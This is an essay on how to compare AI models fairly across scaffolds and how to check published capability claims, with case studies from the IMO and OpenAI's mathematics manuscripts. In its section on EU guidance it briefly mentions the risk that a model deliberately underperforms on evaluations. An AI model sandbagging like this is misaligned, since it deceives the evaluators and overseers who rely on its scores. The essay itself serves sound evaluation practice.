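A tester can choose a model's scaffold but not a person's level of expertise. The tester should therefore recruit both experts and non-experts, then randomly assign the people in each group to systems. Suppose experts succeed on 80% of tasks with system A and 70% with system B, while non-experts succeed on 50% with A and 48% with B. A leads by 10 points among experts and 2 among non-experts. Because people were assigned at random, the tester can attribute both leads to the systems rather than to differences between the people using them.

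The 26-point difference between experts and non-experts is harder to interpret because experts may also be more motivated or have more experience with AI, and randomly assigning people to systems does not control for these differences. The experiment shows which system is better for each group, but not how much a non-expert would gain by becoming an expert.

Users of both systems should have the same training time, budget and access to help. If only one system's users can send questions to its developers, the result partly measures the developers' help. The budget should be set in dollars if the question is which system to buy, or in tokens if it is how efficiently each model uses them. Even under equal conditions, an hour of training on one system won't make up for a year of using the other.

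A test with nearly 400 people per system can detect an average lead of 10 points. Showing that A's lead is 10 points larger among experts than among non-experts takes four times as many people, or about 3,100 in all. Fewer are enough if everyone uses both systems on different tasks, with half starting on A. What people learn about prompting on the first system may help them on the second, so the tester should also report separate results for the first system each person used.

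Crossing two models, two scaffolds and two kinds of user gives eight groups of people. It is usually cheaper to test every combination of model and scaffold in automated runs, then recruit people only for the combinations they would actually use.

### Preparing the runs

The tester first writes down the question, the scoring rule, the combinations to compare and how to count crashed runs. A crossed design is meant for measuring what the model itself contributes, not for choosing between products as sold.

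Registering this plan publicly lets readers see later changes. Starace, whose experiment on GAIA crossed five models with three scaffolds, published a list of departures from his plan. The list includes the fact that the scaffolds had unequal tools, so readers can discount the comparisons this difference affects.

The next step is to put equal effort into tuning each model, or at least to record the effort. Even careful evaluators often tune unequally. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper and did less tuning for the rest. A useful log lists the hours worked, the money spent, and every prompt and setting tried, including the ones the team rejected.

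Tuning needs its own tasks. In July 2026 the government AI institutes' joint guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), called the failure to separate tuning from final testing one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three sets with no tasks in common:

- two to five tasks for exploring how the model behaves;
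- 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning;
- the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score, which nobody should look at during tuning.

The guidance describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets matters more. With those percentages, the final set would often be too small for comparing models. On a benchmark of 240 tasks, tuning on 75% leaves 60 for the final score, and a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Tuning on 40 tasks and scoring on 200 reduces the margin to about 7 points. Tasks from the same code base should all go into the same set, or the engineers may tune the scaffold to code that appears in the final test.

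### Running and analysing the comparison

Every combination of model and scaffold should run on the same scored tasks, with the same machines, time limits and graders. Alternating between combinations during the day prevents heavy traffic from slowing only one model. A small trial helps find faults before the full run. Starace planned 6,255 attempts and completed 5,907, and half of his 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level were missing attempts.

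He ran one analysis that counted the spoiled attempts as failures and another that left them out. A third kept only the questions that every combination had completed at least once, so that no scaffold benefited from an easier set. If a conclusion changes between such analyses, it depends on how the tester treats the crashes.

Pairing the results by task makes a comparison much more precise without any extra runs. Suppose that in scaffold T, A solves 124 of 200 tasks and B solves 108, a lead of 8 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a 95% interval from about −2 to 18 points, so the lead could be due to chance. But both models solved 98 of the tasks and neither solved 66, so those tasks don't favour either model. Of the remaining 36, A alone solved 26 and B alone solved 10. An interval based on these pairs runs from about 2 to 14 points, which excludes zero.

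Repeated attempts at a question don't count as new questions, so Starace used a clustered bootstrap, which keeps all the attempts at a question together. A computer draws questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores. It does this 5,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Starace used the same draws for all three scaffolds, which kept the comparison paired.

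His main statistic is the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold. This gap can't be negative, so noise alone makes it positive. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 4 points, the best and worst would still differ by nearly 7 points on average. An interval for the gap that narrowly excludes zero, as GPT-5.5's does in his results, is therefore weak evidence that the scaffolds differ. Comparisons named in advance, such as model A's lead over model B in each scaffold, are safer.

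The tester also needs an interval for the difference between A's leads in S and T, because that difference measures the interaction. This interval will usually be about twice as wide as the one for A's average lead. Larger experiments can use a mixed model, a regression that allows each task its own difficulty. Starace used one and found that scaffold effects vary by model. NIST, the American standards institute, applied this kind of analysis to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

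The report should give the cost of each combination of model and scaffold beside its score. In Starace's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the planner-then-executor scaffold had the lowest cost per correct answer at both levels of difficulty and was the most accurate on the harder questions. A buyer would not have had to trade accuracy for price on those questions. Starace calculated costs from token counts, and these can differ from the amount billed, so a report should state which it uses.

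### When a model or scaffold is closed

Some companies allow only their own models in their scaffolds, and others sell a model only as part of a product. The tester can often still run three of the four combinations. If B can't run in S, the first table loses B's score of 66. A scores 8 points higher in S than in T. If we assume the same gain for B, its missing score would be 62 and A would lead by 8 points in both scaffolds, which is close to the true average lead of 6.

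The same method fails in the second table. A gains 12 points from moving to S, so the prediction for B in S is 82, but the true score is 58. Three combinations can't reveal an interaction, so the tester should report A's 10-point deficit in T as a measurement and any figure for the gap between the models in S as an assumption.

If each model runs only in its own scaffold, the tester has only the two scores, 70 and 54, and the best approach is to report a range. Suppose that tests of similar scaffolds suggest S could be anywhere from 2 points worse than T to 12 points better. After adjusting for the scaffolds, A's lead is between 4 and 18 points. The report should give the reasons for the range it assumes for the scaffolds, because assuming a narrower one produces a more impressive result.

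It also helps to calculate how large a scaffold effect would have to be to erase the gap. Here, scaffold S would have to add 16 points more than scaffold T. A reasonable guess for two competent coding scaffolds is a difference of 0 to 5 points, but the median difference among the public pairs that Donahue collected is 15.6 points. With 200 tasks for each model and no records to pair, sampling error puts the lower end of the 95% interval around the 16-point gap at about 7, so a scaffold advantage of 7 points could be enough.

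A third party may be able to run the missing combination under a confidentiality agreement, and it doesn't need to run the whole benchmark. With 100 tasks, the margin of error would be about 8 points if the two models' results match about as often as in the pairing example. The third party should choose the tasks at random and agree with both companies in advance that it can publish the result whichever model scores higher.

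### What to disclose

Gringras and Salahshoor designed VERSIO-AI, their reporting checklist, for papers that test a named language model on an applied task. Version 1.2 has 13 items based on the configuration details they checked for in their audit, including reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, sampling temperature and prompt design. Medical research already has reporting standards for clinical trials and prediction models that use AI. Researchers following one of these can add VERSIO-AI's items on how they elicited the model's performance, and others can use the checklist alone.

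They call it a candidate specification and opened it to comments for 60 days. They want journals to enforce it and funders to require it for grants. A completed checklist shows what the researchers tested, but not whether a better configuration would have changed the result.

For the scaffold, Zhang and colleagues propose a more detailed "Harness Card". It covers where the system runs, its tools, context, control loop, logs, checks on the work and permissions, including the points at which a person must approve an action. A comparison also needs information about tuning effort and the expertise of the users. An invented disclosure for a crossed test might read:

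> We tested the 3 June versions of models A and B, at high reasoning effort and with standard safeguards, in scaffolds S 2.1 and T 5.0. The models had no internet access and could use at most 2 million tokens per attempt. Two engineers spent 20 hours tuning each combination of model and scaffold, using 40 practice tasks, and tried 11 prompts. We then scored each combination on 200 other tasks, with three attempts at each task. Of the 2,400 attempts, 14 crashed, and we counted those as failures. No person helped during the runs. The total cost, excluding tuning, was $3,600. The results for every task are public.

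The results for every task may be the most useful thing to publish, because other people can use them to compare the models task by task, count crashes differently or leave out faulty tasks.

### Official guidance on elicitation

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that could cause large-scale harm. Developers who sign it commit to evaluations with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that a model deliberately does badly. The code gives compute, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as examples of what to adapt. At a minimum, developers must match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and the scaffolds and tools it is expected to be used with.

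This is a standard for best-effort testing, so two developers could both meet it with very different scaffolds, and their scores still wouldn't show which model is more capable. But the code also requires "internal validity", which developers can show, for example, by controlling for confounding variables and by rerunning tests with individual parts changed, such as the strength of the prompts. A crossed design does both, although the code doesn't name it.

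Under the code, a developer can avoid outside evaluation of a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One requirement is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. A more capable model could meet this requirement if it were tested with a weak prompt or a small budget. The code asks for a wide safety margin to cover measurement error and missing information about the reference model. Running both models under the same conditions would further reduce the risk of wrongly exempting the new one.

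The code bars developers from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test inputs and outputs without express permission. Third parties testing closed systems could ask for the same term to keep their tasks private.

The code's standard is hard to apply because it defines the state of the art only as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that neither the code nor the AI Act settles what makes a practice state of the art, and that the wider expert community should develop the standard continuously. Signing the code is also optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, which the European Commission can enforce for these models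 from 2 August 2026.

American guidance is voluntary and less settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyse and report the results. Its term for elicitation is "performance optimisation", according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose July guidance builds on the draft.

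The network's guidance gives the most direct advice on comparisons. It says scoring should always be the same for every model, but whether to standardise prompts and settings depends on the goal. Testers should keep them constant to learn whether a particular prompt works better for a particular model, and adapt them to each model to learn what it is capable of. The guidance also warns that elicitation can overfit and make a model look better than it is. For tests of agents, where scaffolds matter most, it refers readers to other documents, though it says many of its practices still apply.

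### The objection that crossing costs too much

The number of runs grows quickly. Six models in four scaffolds make 24 combinations, so 200 tasks with three attempts each would take 14,400 runs. Starace, an independent researcher, tested 15 combinations on 139 questions, with reasoning mode off to save money.

A partial design is often enough. With two models, the tester can run all 200 tasks three times in S, then a random 50 of them twice in T. That takes 1,400 runs instead of 2,400. The margin of error for A's lead in T would be about 12 points, so the test would probably reveal a reversal as large as the one in the second table but would miss a small interaction like the one in the first. If the ranking looks different in T, the tester can pay for more runs there.

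With more models, not every model has to run in every scaffold. Suppose model A runs in scaffolds S and T, B in T and R, and C in R and S. Each pair of models then shares a scaffold, and the benchmark runs six times instead of nine. The model and scaffold effects can be estimated if interactions between models and scaffolds are small, but six runs leave little information for checking this, so the report has to state it as an assumption.

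The network acknowledges in its guidance that outside evaluators have limited resources, and says it is still an open question which practices they should prioritize. For ranking models, running a subset of tasks in a second scaffold is usually more useful than a fourth or fifth attempt in the first. Extra attempts reduce the noise in a ranking but can't show whether the ranking depends on the scaffold.

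### The objection that equal effort cannot be measured

Twenty hours of work on each model isn't necessarily equal effort. An engineer who has used one of the models for a year will make faster progress with it, and one model may improve with simple changes while another needs a new tool. Counting dollars or prompts has similar problems.

This objection is largely right, but a tester can measure how much the result depends on effort. Suppose the engineers record each model's score on a fixed set of practice tasks as they work:

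| Hours of tuning | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| 20 | 63 | 58 | 5 |
| 40 | 64 | 62 | 2 |

A has almost stopped improving by 40 hours, while B is still gaining. Reporting only the 10-hour result would make A look clearly better, but a fairer conclusion is that A needs less tuning. If both scores had leveled off with the gap still at 8 points, the exact number of hours would matter much less.

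Having every team tune both models, with half the teams starting with A, can reduce the effect of differences between engineers. An automatic prompt optimiser given the same number of trials for each model is cheaper and easier to repeat. It may be biased, particularly if it relies on one of the models under test, so it is better to run it on a third company's model. Neither method shows what a much better engineer would have achieved, so anyone reporting a best-effort score should always state the effort behind it.

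## Checking a published claim

Few readers of an AI announcement can run their own tests, let alone a crossed design. They have the company's account, perhaps the model's answers, and whatever outsiders have found. From these they can often tell which parts of a claim someone has checked and which rest on the company's word.

### Seven questions for the reader

1. What did the testers run? They should name the model version, settings, scaffold and tools. Nobody can match "an experimental model" to a product.
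2. Who ran it? A company that tests its own model also chooses the conditions, and whether to announce the result.
3. How many attempts did the system get, and who or what chose among them?
4. What did people contribute? They may have given hints, reworded the questions, picked a method or edited the answers.
5. Who graded the answers, and by what standard?
6. Which failures are missing? A list of solved problems means little without the number tried.
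7. Can anyone else run it?

"Not disclosed" is a useful answer to any of these questions, because it shows which part of the claim readers have to take on trust.

The question about grading also applies to claims that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Thomas Bloom's reply that "open" in his catalogue means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which is useful but not a discovery. Asking who had judged the problems to be unsolved would have exposed the mistake before the announcement.

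### Two gold-level scores in July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. They get six problems, worth seven points each, over two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. In 2025 a gold medal required at least 35 of the 42 points. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored exactly 35, with full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth.

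*OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, an online discussion, reproduces OpenAI's announcement, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes what Google DeepMind disclosed. MathArena, which tests models on new competitions, gave the 2025 IMO problems to public models. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes how MathArena selected the models' answers.

| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | MathArena |
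|---|---|---|---|
| What did they run? | An unnamed experimental reasoning model, without tools or internet | An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, with extra training on proofs | Public models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 |
| Who ran it? | The developer | The developer | An outside project |
| How many attempts, and what selection? | One submission per problem; no account of how the model arrived at it | One submission per problem, after exploring an undisclosed number of solutions in parallel | Four submissions per problem, each the winner among 32 candidates that the model judged itself |
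| What did people contribute? | The official problem statements; no prompt published | General hints on Olympiad problems and a collection of good solutions; no prompt published | The same procedure for each model |
| Who graded it? | OpenAI's own panel of three former medallists, who had to agree | Olympiad coordinators | MathArena, with its own marking scheme |
| Which failures are missing? | Any other runs | Any other runs | None known; it published low scores |
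| Can others run it? | No | Only a version of it, promised to trusted testers and then to subscribers | Yes |

The missing prompts matter because even a tiny addition can reveal how to solve a problem. Problem 4 describes a sequence in which each number is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the one before, and asks for every possible first number. Six is one of them, since its proper divisors 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6 again. In the discussion under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one reader says a prompt for this problem containing the number 6 would amount to cheating. Both companies presented their results as free of that kind of help, and nothing suggests otherwise, but outsiders couldn't check.

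People involved in the Olympiad disagreed about the grading. Google DeepMind took part in the organisers' arrangements for AI companies and OpenAI did not, according to The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025). The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points and praised the proofs. But a coordinator who had graded the students' work wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual graders is very different from the full official process. The coordinator described company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking for marks on the spot. Students' marks, by contrast, come from confidential marking schemes and discussion with team leaders and other coordinators. Neither account names the company with the laptops.

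This dispute has little effect on the two scores, because both companies published their proofs and any competent mathematician can mark them. Epoch AI describes the five solutions as free of logical gaps. But Dolinar said that the organisers "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of compute, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. His confirmation of a score therefore covers only the submitted proofs.

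On the same problems, *MathArena* reports that every public model scored below 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of those released before the contest, got 31.6%, or about 13 points. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl writes that no public model produced a completely correct solution, but Epoch AI says that Gemini solved problem 3 in at least one of its four submissions. On either account, the unreleased models seemed to be more than 20 points ahead.

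### A public model in a self-checking scaffold

Within days, two academics reported the same five solutions from a model that anyone could use. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, explain that the model could spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning in one call. On a typical Olympiad problem it used nearly all of them and still hadn't finished. Their scaffold spreads the work over many calls to the same model:

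1. The model writes a number of candidate solutions.
2. In a new call, with a fresh reasoning budget, it reviews and improves each one.
3. Another call acts as a strict grader. It lists critical errors, which break the proof, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but lacks an argument.
4. A further call checks this list for false alarms, and the model then revises its solution. The grading and revision repeat as often as necessary.
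5. The scaffold accepts a solution only if it passes the grader five times.

Huang and Yang first gave the model hints on two of the problems, telling it to try induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. They argued that a larger system would try these standard methods anyway, so the hints mainly saved computing time. A later version of the paper supports their argument, because the scaffold solved both problems without hints, though it used more computation and they don't specify how much. The scaffold also solved the same five problems with Grok 4 and GPT-5, and failed on the sixth with all three models.

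The apparent gap between public and unreleased models was therefore largely due to elicitation. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from about 13 points to a claimed 35 without further training. Even the 13 points came from a fairly generous test, since Epoch AI estimates that choosing the best of 32 candidates used ten to a hundred times the compute of a single answer. A reader who attributed the difference between MathArena's 13 points and the companies' 35 to the models would have badly underestimated what the public could already do with available models.

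The result doesn't show that the public model was as good as the unreleased ones. Huang and Yang publish the proofs but name no outside grader. They also don't give the total number of runs, so Gemini may have needed far more computing than its rivals. Their summary gives the accuracy as about 85.7%, although five problems out of six is 83.3%. The exam was also poorly suited to detecting a difference between the models. On a difficulty scale that the American team's coach uses, the five solved problems rated between 5 and 25 and the sixth rated 50, so a model that could just manage 25 would have got the same score as one that could manage 45. In May, according to Epoch AI, Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30.

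A contest held after Huang and Yang published their code provides better evidence for the scaffold. MathArena tested the scaffold on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, which is for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% in the scaffold, which would have placed it 92nd and 3rd among 434 human participants. An outside group ran this test with the same model in both conditions, and the scaffold's designers could not have tuned it to the problems. The scaffold also used more compute, so the 37-point gain reflects both its design and the extra compute.

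An academic scaffold has since done well on much harder mathematics. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that a system built at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University got the best result in a 2026 test, solving six or seven of the ten problems. Its core is a ChatGPT model that can consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it gets stuck.

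### Tao's altered Olympiad

Terence Tao made the general argument in three posts on the social network Mastodon in July 2025. Tao wrote that people are tempted to see capability as a single quantity, so that a task is either within reach of AI or not. In his view it varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and assistance a tool gets and on how people report the results. He then imagined changes to the Olympiad itself:

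- The students get several days for each problem. Alternatively, the team leader puts them in a machine where months pass for them while the clock outside shows four and a half hours.
- The leader rewrites the questions in a more convenient form.
- The students may use calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks and the internet.
- All six work on the same problem together and share their partial results.
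- The leader suggests promising approaches and steers students away from dead ends.
- Each student writes a solution, and the leader submits only the best.
- If nobody finds a good solution, the team silently withdraws and no one hears that it took part.

A team that might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these altered ones, even though the students would still have written every solution. Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, unless someone other than the competitors controls the method. He also declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company hadn't disclosed in advance, and later added that his comments weren't about any single result.

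Many readers still took Tao's comments as a criticism of OpenAI. One participant in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* replied that most of the conditions didn't apply because, unless OpenAI was lying, it hadn't rewritten the questions, provided tools, intervened during the run or hand-picked the answers. Another answered that Tao was asking for something broader, that companies register their tests in advance so the public hears about the failures too.

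The reply is right about some of the conditions. OpenAI said that its model read the official statements, had no tools or internet, and followed the same rules as the students, which would exclude hints. But OpenAI kept to the students' time limit without limiting the computing done within it, and it credited part of its success to increased computing at the time of the test. This is close to Tao's time machine. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't say whether several copies of the model worked in parallel or how the submitted proof was chosen. Automatic selection from many attempts can raise a score as much as selection by a person. Google DeepMind's own description includes two items from Tao's list, parallel work and general hints.

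A different objection is that the conditions hardly matter. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* points out that nearly all students would still score zero with most of these advantages, and that AI can run many copies at once in real use. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that the models did something remarkable, but the piece concedes that the conditions matter when comparing models of similar ability. That part of Tao's argument still holds, and Huang and Yang's experiment supports it. Extra working time, many attempts and a check before submission raised one model's score from poor to gold level.

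### Perfect scores in 2026

A year later, two Chinese technology companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each announced a perfect score of 42 points at the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an AFP report published by GMA News. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

The conditions were clearer than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention and that the companies sent their solutions to the organisers for grading. It described its result as a perfect score under the Olympiad's official judging process. But the article doesn't quote any organisers, so it doesn't establish that the Olympiad confirmed either score. It also doesn't give the compute, the number of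 attempts or the selection method.

The same article includes a claim that is easier to test. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, said on LinkedIn that he gave the problems to four leading models and all of them scored 42. The article doesn't say who marked the proofs or what prompts he used. One of the four was the open-weight model Kimi K3, so other people could repeat that part of the test.

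If Das is right, full marks at the Olympiad no longer distinguish a company's special system from a model the public can use. His result would also make the companies' claims more plausible, since they would need no secret advantage to get the same score.

### 722 manuscripts from a model outsiders could not run

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many contain claimed answers to open research questions, which have no answer key.

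OpenAI ran the model itself and hasn't disclosed the model's name. It did say how many problems it had tried, about 4,000 according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In August, Willison (2026) had noticed that OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gave no such number for its ten results.

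The new figure still doesn't give a success rate. 372 divided by 4,000 is about 9%, but one family can contain several results, and OpenAI published only results it considered significant enough. The share of problems solved could be higher because of the results it left out, or lower if many of the proofs are wrong.

There is less information about attempts and human help. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure and used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute each. Two of the most prominent results, one on the Riemann zeta function and one on the Hodge conjecture, were exceptions. A person also edited the zeta paper to make it more readable. OpenAI released shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 families but didn't publish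 the prompts.

OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but the group hasn't endorsed the results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The count is 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI revised another 14 to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. As of mid-October, most of the collection had not been independently reviewed.

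### Checking the proof and checking how the model found it

The withdrawn papers show that outsiders can check a proof without access to the model. A mathematician needs only the manuscript to find a sign error. If the proof is also written in Lean, the computer checks the steps, and a person only has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Someone who knows the field must still judge whether the result is new and important.

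Such checks can be slow even when everything is public. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it at once as a journal editor. An unclearly written proof may still be correct, but it takes longer to verify.

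The manuscript can't show how many attempts the model needed, whether a person suggested the key idea, or whether the model had seen related work. To check this, an outsider needs the prompts, the records of failed runs, information about the training data and preferably the model itself. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances between points in the plane. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* says that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, and that the model was a general one, without special training in mathematics or a scaffold for searching through proof strategies. Mathematicians could confirm the disproof, but outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for its description of the model.

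In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion. It said its model had worked for about 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. Records of what the model received before and during the run might settle this dispute over credit, but a Lean proof couldn't, because it would look the same whoever had the idea.

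Releasing the model later would only partly solve the problem. Outsiders could then see what it does with an ordinary prompt, but if they gave it the same 4,000 problems, it might reproduce the published manuscripts. They would need new problems, preferably chosen by people outside the company. In First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that worked roughly that way, leading mathematicians set ten research-level problems from their own fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts. OpenAI therefore couldn't choose problems that suited its model, and outsiders could mark the attempts, though they still couldn't run the model.
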